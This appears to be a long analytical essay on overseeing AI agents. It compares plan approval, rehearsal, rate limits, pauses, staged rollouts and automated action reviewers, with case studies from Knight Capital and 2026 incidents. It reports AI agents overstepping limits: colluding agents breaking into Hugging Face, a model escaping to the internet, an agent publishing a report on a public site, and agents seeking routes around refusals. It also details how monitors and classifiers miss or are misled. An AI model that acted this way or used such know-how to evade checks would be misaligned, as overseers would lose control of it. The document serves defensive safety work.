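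*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) comes closest to testing plan approval, although no person approved the plans. Its agents rehearsed a sequence of tool calls in a world model, chose a final plan and then executed it. On 24 tasks, every real tool call in the rehearsed plans succeeded, compared with 77.7% for an ordinary agent that decided as it went along. But the ordinary agent scored 46.8 out of 100 for fulfilling the user's request, while the six versions with rehearsal scored between 31.4 and 38.5. The ordinary agent could retry after a failure, but the tests left out plan revision because it was expensive. The results suggest that a plan can run without errors and still miss what the user wanted, so people who approve plans need some way of changing them later.

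### Evidence that rehearsal prevents harm

Some systems score predictions against safety rules, which brings the constraints c into the calculation. In SafePred, which Chen and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer, a world model predicts the next screen and the longer-term effects of each candidate action. It then lists the rules that the action would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score. If every candidate is too risky, the agent receives guidance and revises the action and its overall plan. Chen and colleagues report over 97.6% safety performance on two benchmarks, which covered prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour. This is direct evidence of prevented harm, but only in simulated tests that the system's developers ran.

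*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no predictions, agents that could read predictions as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on predictions. The table shows results for the first and last groups across four models. For the digital workflows, it reports safety adherence, which measures how well the agent kept to the rules. For the household simulations, it reports the share of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

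| Model | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The enforced check made all four models safer in the digital workflows, although GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of the work. Only Gemini became safer in the household tasks. Optional forecasts helped less, and they lowered safety adherence for two models in the digital workflows, even though agents that consulted a forecast changed their action about nine times in ten. Developers concerned with safety therefore have more reason to enforce a check than to offer agents an optional forecast.

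It is less clear that the safety gains come from foresight. Zhao and colleagues found that the gains could persist even when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. One explanation is that the check forces a second look at the action, which helps even when the prediction is wrong. When they supplied predictions verified in a sandbox, agents still broke rules later in the task. A successful rehearsal of one step therefore doesn't assure a reviewer that later steps will be safe.

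The world models also missed many risks, especially several steps ahead. Their overall accuracy could still be high, because most actions were safe.

None of these experiments showed a rehearsal to a human reviewer, so they did not test whether people catch more dangerous plans when they can see the predicted effects. Users' rejections suggest that people engage with plans, and separate benchmark results suggest that enforced predictions can reduce some harms.

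### Where the real run departs from the rehearsal

A sandbox can differ from the real system in ways that matter. The copy of the shared folder may date from last night and lack a file that a colleague added this morning. The copied drive may have a recycle bin when the real one doesn't. Making the copy more realistic can also be dangerous, since a sandbox with working email credentials can send real messages during the rehearsal. A developer usually can't copy someone else's system, such as an airline's booking site. There, the agent can fill in the form and stop before pressing the last button, or rely on a world model's prediction of what the button does. According to Imgrund and colleagues, attackers can mislead checks that rely on world models.

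People are harder to simulate than software. Suppose the agent plans to email the team and delete the drafts if nobody objects by Friday. The simulated colleagues in the rehearsal reply promptly and agree, but one of the real colleagues is on leave, and another needs the drafts for a legal dispute and hasn't read the email. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants across 165 tasks. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving, which made the tasks easier for the agent. A rehearsal with such users would tend to make any plan that depends on other people look safer than it is.

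The agent may also change its plan after approval if a step fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A reviewer could reasonably have approved uploading the report to the internal drive, but couldn't have refused the public upload, because it wasn't in the plan.

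### Asking again when the plan changes

Defenders of plan approval reply that the agent should return for approval whenever it departs from the plan. The software must then compare each proposed action with what the user approved, and the plan's wording often isn't precise enough for that. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study with an assistant for everyday tasks, people first edited a step-by-step plan, and the model then turned the steps into individual actions. A step such as "remove outdated drafts" could become many different delete commands, all arguably faithful to it.

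A rehearsal gives the software a more exact record to check the execution against. In the example, the user can approve the list of files instead of the pattern that produced it. Just before the deletion, the software repeats the dry run. If a new file has appeared or the agent has changed the folder, the new list won't match the approved one, and execution stops. The user then needs to examine only the difference. This check also works if the agent has been hijacked, as long as the agent can't control the software that compares the lists.

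Side effects are harder to pin down this way, and the developer still has to decide which differences count. If every retry or renamed temporary file needs new approval, the user will again have to read hundreds of prompts. If the software ignores small changes, it may miss an important one that looks small.

Asking users for confirmation again partway through a task needn't slow the work down overall. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested confirmation at intermediate points with 48 participants, after earlier users had disliked checking an agent's work only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. People who find an error early have less to redo. However, these results don't show that participants prevented more harm.

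### Rehearsing only what nobody can undo

Rehearsing every step is expensive. In Zhao and colleagues' digital workflows, the enforced check used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) as running without predictions. Proponents therefore suggest rehearsing only irreversible steps. In the example with 300 actions, the agent would use the best copy available to rehearse only the six that could do lasting damage, and the user would have less to read.

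Agents can reduce the number further by choosing reversible actions. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues recommend preferring drafts, recycle bins and staged execution wherever the task permits. Moving the old drafts to an archive for a month would give the reporting program time to fail while somebody could still restore the template. Emptying the archive would then be the only irreversible step, and the team could base that decision on a month of real use instead of a rehearsal.

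Irreversible steps are hard to recognise in advance. The Python upgrade looked reversible because anyone can reinstall the old version, but other services may have stopped working by then. If a developer rehearses only the actions that look dangerous, an upgrade like that will run on the real machine without a rehearsal.

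## The case for rate limits, pauses and staged rollouts

Approval gates and rehearsals both depend on somebody recognising a dangerous action before it runs, so an action that looks safe, like the Python upgrade, will get past either. Some bad actions will therefore get through, and rate limits, pauses and staged rollouts reduce how many can run before anyone notices.

Under this approach, nobody has to judge every action correctly. A reviewer at a gate may have twenty seconds to spot the one harmful deletion in a thousand. Someone watching a rate-limited agent only has to notice within a few minutes that something has gone wrong, and 30 files missing from a folder are easier to recognise than a delete command with the wrong target.

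### A bound on the damage

Suppose N agents each take r actions per second, and people need T seconds to detect a problem and stop the agents. Each agent takes r × T actions in that time, so all of them together take N × r × T. If each action does harm h, the total harm H is roughly

H ≈ N × r × T × h

The result is an upper limit if h is the most harm any single action can do, because even a malfunctioning agent usually does some harmless work.

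If an agent deletes ten files a second and a person needs five minutes to respond, the agent deletes 3,000 files in that time. With a rate limit of one deletion every ten seconds, it deletes only 30 in the same five minutes, and somebody could plausibly restore those by hand in an afternoon.

Because the four factors multiply, halving any of them halves the harm. Staged rollout keeps N small at first, narrow permissions reduce h, and a pause reduces T. To get from 3,000 files to 30 without slowing the agent, the person would have to respond in three seconds, which nobody can do reliably.

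Software can respond that fast if it can count the harm. Suppose an agent deletes r files per second, an alarm sounds after k deletions, and a person then takes T₂ seconds to stop the agent. The agent deletes k + r × T₂ files in total. With k = 10 and T₂ = 300, that is 3,010 files at full speed and 40 under the rate limit. If the alarm pauses the agent automatically, the agent deletes only ten files, whatever its speed. But the rule can't distinguish a disaster from a large, legitimate job. An agent with permission to clear 213 old drafts would stop after the tenth. A rate limit is more useful where only a person can tell a good deletion from a bad one.

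### Where the bound fails

A rate limit only delays a single irreversible command, such as the one that deletes the shared branches. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues point out that commands and calls to other programs combine many small steps into one, so each mistake does more damage. A limit should therefore count the files or branches affected as well as the commands. An action that does all its damage at once still needs an approval gate.

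Many agents can each stay under its own rate limit and still do great damage together. A thousand agents that each delete one file every ten seconds delete 100 files a second, or 30,000 in five minutes. To prevent this, the file server has to limit the total deletions by all agents.

Harm can also accumulate too slowly for anyone to notice. An agent that enters one wrong price a minute in a shop's catalogue would stay under most rate limits. If the first complaint arrives after 90 days, the agent will have made 129,600 wrong entries. Slowing an agent may delay discovery, because people notice 3,000 files vanishing at once sooner than they notice files vanishing gradually. Checking a random sample every week would help more here than a lower rate limit, because it would limit how long the errors go unnoticed.

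The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to time. If an agent leaks a password, others can use it, so N and h may both rise while people are still investigating.

Delays have a similar weakness. Suppose a mail program holds every deletion for 24 hours so that the owner can cancel it. If the owner checks the queue in time 10% of the time and recognises 90% of the mistakes there, the delay prevents 9% of the bad deletions and postpones the other 91% by a day. Extending the delay to 48 hours helps only if it makes the owner more likely to check in time, and a daily message listing the pending deletions would probably help more. Slowing the agent works better when the person already knows about the problem. If Summer Yue's run to her Mac mini took two minutes, she would have lost about a dozen emails under a limit of one deletion every ten seconds.

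### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its trading software acted faster than its staff could respond. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

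Knight's software filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. That morning, one of its eight servers was still running old code that no longer registered when an order had been filled. The server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending orders to the exchanges after they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it would have to buy back.

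On average, the software made about 1,500 trades a second, and Knight lost about $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping the software within a minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million. This is a rough estimate, because the loss also depended on how share prices moved.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

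Once the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's internal accounts. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the account's $2 million limit, which no software enforced. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the business, so it knew how to build one.

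Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same error as the eighth. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, they could have disconnected the system before looking for the cause.

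Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders beyond preset financial limits. The case is good evidence that attentive, well-paid professionals can fail to stop a fast system in time. It is weaker evidence about AI agents that look for ways around their limits, because Knight's software followed fixed rules and even a simple enforced cap would probably have worked.

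### When to pause

A pause trigger is a condition that halts the agent or requires someone to halt it. The simplest triggers are limits on deletions, spending or messages. Another kind compares what goes into a system with what comes out. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking such a control, which would have shown its software sending out millions of orders for 212 coming in.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most serious alerts about models in training and testing. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This makes stopping the default, so someone who is unsure whether an alert matters no longer has to justify interrupting expensive work. The rule covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve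 tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

An agent can do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI allows up to another 30 minutes between detecting a concern and notifying staff, so an hour could pass before a pause. At ten actions a second, one agent could take 36,000 actions in that hour. The rule suits problems that develop over hours or days, but stopping a mass deletion requires an automatic pause. OpenAI is working on software that would automatically end an evaluation if the staff on call don't answer.

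Frequent false alarms from a trigger can tire people just as permission prompts do. A trigger that counts something concrete, such as deleted files, at least lets them see why the agent stopped.

### Where to stop, and what remains

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving old drafts to an archive. If it copies each file, checks the copy and then deletes the original, a pause at any moment leaves at worst a duplicate. If it deletes the originals before the copies are safe, a badly timed pause may lose a file. Similarly, an agent that pauses after paying a supplier but before recording the payment may pay again when it resumes.

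A safe stopping point is a moment when the work done so far makes sense without the rest. Developers can create such points by ordering steps so that stopping between them does no harm, or by grouping steps into a transaction, a set of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The agent can then finish its current group before it pauses, but the time this takes counts towards T. If a group lasts a minute, an agent working at ten actions a second may take another 600 actions after the order to stop. Operators therefore also need an immediate stop for cases where finishing the group would do more harm than leaving the job half done.

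Pausing an agent may not stop everything it started. A script may still be running, a scheduled email may still go out, and a colleague may act on a message the agent sent before the pause. Whoever orders the pause needs a list of what could still happen, and the software should stop the agent's background jobs along with the agent. Before resuming, the agent should check which of its steps took effect and whether anything else has changed.

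### Widening access in stages

Staged rollout limits how much an agent can reach when a problem begins, and a pause then limits how long the problem lasts. A rollout often starts with shadow running, in which the agent proposes actions on real work but executes none of them. People keep doing the work and compare the agent's proposals with what they did. The developer then gives the agent limited permissions and later makes it available to more users.

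The table shows how a company might introduce an agent that cleans up old branches. The thresholds are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Move forward after | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | List the branches it would delete | 300 correct proposals in a row | Not applicable, since nothing has run |
| Limited permissions | Delete merged branches on one programmer's machine | A month in which nobody had to restore a branch | It tries to delete anything on the shared server |
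| Small release | Delete up to ten shared branches a day for one team | Three months without lost work, and a successful test of the backups | Anyone loses unfinished work |
| Wider release | Serve every team, under a common daily ceiling | Not applicable | Anyone loses unfinished work, or the developer replaces the model |

A trial without mistakes is weak evidence that an agent won't make rare ones. If an agent makes mistakes at a rate p, its chance of making none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 proposals with no mistakes, the team can therefore be about 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%. At a 1% error rate, an agent that deletes ten shared branches a day would delete a wrong one about every ten days. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 proposals with no mistakes. The calculation also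 assumes that later work resembles the trial. Early stages are therefore better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare disasters, which is a reason to keep the daily ceiling after the agent has done well.

Shadow running also can't reveal side effects, because the agent doesn't carry out its actions. If a monthly report depends on a branch the agent would delete, the team won't find out until the agent starts deleting branches.

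The criteria for moving back need to exist before the rollout starts, while nobody yet depends on the agent. They should also cover changes to the agent itself, because one model's record is weak evidence of how its replacement will perform. Chen and colleagues treat maintenance as a separate stage in an agent's life because models, tools and screens change after release.

Knight had installed its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time over several days. This gave little protection, because the stock exchange programme that used the code didn't begin until 1 August, so the code had handled no real orders of that kind by the time the rollout finished. A check by a second technician could have revealed that one server had been missed, but Knight didn't require one.

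### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged rollout that OpenAI stopped and later tried again. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI withdrew access. It then built new tests from those failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the model's whole sequence of actions. When the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

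Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but gave no figures. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. That seems generous for one of them, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine and failed only because it timed out. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

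OpenAI published this account on 20 July. On the same day, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR staff investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research; both organisations study AI risks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 had found the shared message board within hours of the first message.

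OpenAI's technical report gives the timing.

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity by agents. The responders on call investigated and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5–7 July:** After an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** Agents began to communicate again and reached the internet.
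- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion.
- **19 July:** A new alert prompted OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, stopped the tests and began containment.
- **23–29 July:** OpenAI shut down the remaining work that used the model chiefly responsible, along with related models.

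In the harm bound, N was large and T, the time from the first break-in to containment, was about nine days. The attack ended almost a week before the alert that led OpenAI to it. Limits on individual agents might not have helped, because the 70,000 messages and files come to only about 60 per agent over five days. One person reading all 70,000 at twenty seconds each would need nearly ten working weeks. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

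Stopping the agents also required cleanup. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and an alert doesn't stop anything by itself. People had investigated the June alert and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that decision more directly. If it had applied in June and the monitor had rated the alert serious, the responders would have had to pause, because their investigation had confirmed the activity was real. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also concludes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

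Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to the incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in the company's safety policy. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluation, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*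 (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. A few days of use by many people can expose common faults, but not harm that takes weeks to notice. The tighter restriction on cyber abilities therefore offers more protection than the brief head start.

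A broader pause followed on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these. It also improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its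 monitors. There could still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would detect only after an agent had used it.

The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had barred internet access when training resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, which would have lengthened T without anyone knowing. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

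## The case for automated reviewers with humans on call

Supporters of automated review would rather speed up the reviewer than use rate limits and pauses to slow the agent to a pace people can follow. In their approach, a model checks each risky action within seconds and lets most run, and a person hears only about the few cases where the agent can't find an acceptable way forward.

Advocates of automated reviewers argue that few people review an agent's actions carefully. Many users approve whatever appears or turn the prompts off, so an automated reviewer only has to do better than someone who clicks through. It also doesn't tire. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%, and only the testers did worse in longer sessions.

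Developers can also test and repair a model, which is harder with tired users. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see which auto mode would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

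In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar reviewer at OpenAI. Training rewards an agent for completing the user's task, so the agent may treat an approval gate as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system, and three did under the new one. At twenty seconds per action, the person's reading time falls from four hours to one minute. The person could instead spend ten minutes on each of the three and finish in half an hour.

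### Amazon's argument for accountability

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued publicly against relying on repeated approval. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compared reviewers to nurses. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms nurses become less careful, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this normalisation of deviance, where people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. He expects people who approve an agent's actions to do it well at first but soon do it poorly.

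Under his alternative, whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even if they approved none of the steps. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so the log attributes an action to the agent acting on Eric's behalf, rather than to Eric. Amazon also uses three layers of limits on agents' actions. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and software generates narrower permissions for each task.

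Brandwine has found that just refusing an agent's action often fails. An agent that has settled on deleting and recreating a database will respond to a refusal by looking for another way to delete it. Telling the agent that the deletion would disrupt a live service has worked much better.

Accountability gives the person who deploys an agent a reason to set narrow permissions, but it can't stop a deletion that those permissions allow. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* therefore starts with fixed controls outside the model, though it suggests that specialised agents might replace some of them in time. Amazon agrees with Anthropic and OpenAI that repeated approval is a weak safeguard, but trusts a model's judgement less as the replacement.

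AWS also keeps a person in charge of high-consequence operations. The agent gets more autonomy on an operation as records build up of what it recommended, what the person decided and what happened. The outcomes matter most, since approvals alone are weak evidence of reliability.

Amazon required extra reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted code changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The extra reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, because an engineer who reviews a finished change makes far fewer decisions than one who answers every prompt.

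### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described auto mode's design in March 2026. An action passes through up to six steps.

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. The user's own narrow permissions also apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without a model's check, because programmers can review and undo them through the project's version history.
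3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including typed commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, Claude receives a refusal with the reason. It also receives an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
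6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops Claude and hands control to the user. If Claude is running where it has no way to ask a user, the software ends the process.

In our running example, the command to delete the shared branches would reach the classifier, which would block it. Claude could then offer to delete the local branches or ask what the user wanted.

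Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. By default, the classifier trusts only the project's own repository. It has more than twenty rules for what to block, including disabling logs, searching for usable passwords and skipping safety checks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does.

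The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue its way past the check, and the results because they may contain hostile text. But without the results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the actions. That version missed even less, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

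Claude still reads the results, so a separate filter scans them first and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection. When Claude hands part of a job to another agent, the classifier checks the assignment, because the second agent's reviewer would otherwise take Claude's instructions as the user's request and treat everything in them as authorised. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again before the results return to Claude.

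### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions by staff | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release actions but can't block any others. It can therefore reduce false alarms but not add any, and each harmful action it wrongly releases adds a miss.

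Suppose again that five in a thousand actions are dangerous, so 10,000 actions include 50 dangerous ones. The first stage alone would stop about 846 harmless actions and miss about three dangerous ones. Both stages together would stop about 40 harmless actions and miss eight or nine dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts missing about five more dangerous actions to avoid about 800 false alarms. Sending all 846 false alarms to a person would soon cause the fatigue that auto mode exists to prevent, but one of the five extra misses might be the deletion of a live database.

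The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so its 6.6% may look better than it would on new cases. The test therefore shows that the full system misses a substantial share of real overreach, but it doesn't measure that share precisely.

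In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes). When Claude tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases it treated one approval as permission for later actions. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

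### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic's August announcement compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, scoring each for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

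These rates are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode produces ten seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems also flag 149 harmless sessions under manual approval and 407 under auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode, or how many sessions it graded.

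Users also chose their mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage, and those who chose auto mode may have had more experience with agents. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading could also overstate harm under manual approval. If Claude suggests a risky deletion and the user knowingly approves it, the grader may record it as unrequested harm because the user did not ask for it.

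The comparison is still useful because it covers real work and actual harm. It is some evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval. Measuring the size of any benefit would require randomly assigning similar users to the two modes and grading all their sessions or a random sample.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. The files in the sandbox are the user's real files, not copies. Codex must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends most of these requests to a second agent instead of a person. The feature doesn't expand what Codex is allowed to do.

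In the sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

Unlike auto mode's reviewer, the reviewer in auto-review sees the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier actions. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check where the name "job abc123" came from. But the material it reads may include misleading explanations or text written by an attacker. Codex interrupts its work after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

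Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections of three kinds. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and tampering. They say most of the additional misses were too minor to block. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because each company chose its own cases.

They also tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer rarely interrupts. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer is right, because users may have approved requests without reading them, as Trębacz and colleagues say some do.

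Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could word its request innocently or do the harm inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

### From an option to the default

In March Anthropic presented auto mode as an alternative for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts altogether. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change took effect on 14 August, and Hall (2026) confirmed it that day in *PSA*. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some saw a prompt inviting them to switch.

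Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and on cloud platforms so that administrators could evaluate it first. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's own settings can't turn auto mode on, so opening a stranger's code can't switch a user into it.

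On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says its tests informed auto mode across all its products, but the results it has published cover only Claude Code. Coding is a favourable case because version history makes many mistakes reversible. A misaddressed email like the one Operator sent is harder to undo, and a classifier may lack the information to identify the intended recipient.

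### Harm that the reviewer can't see

Some automated reviewers don't check every action. Auto mode's classifier skips edits inside the project, and Auto-review skips whatever happens inside the sandbox. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the overreach in a set of 253 actions, partly because some of the harmful actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier. Ambiguous requests are harder than ordinary work, so the 81% doesn't measure the miss rate in everyday use.

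A reviewer can also read a command without knowing what it will do. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but a file in the project defines what the command does, and in some projects it might delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested several automated reviewers on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same command. With auto mode, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. In a more varied set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with an agent that needed no approval, although that agent ran in different software. The agent and the classifier in the auto mode tests also used models from companies other than Anthropic, so auto mode may do better with Anthropic's own.

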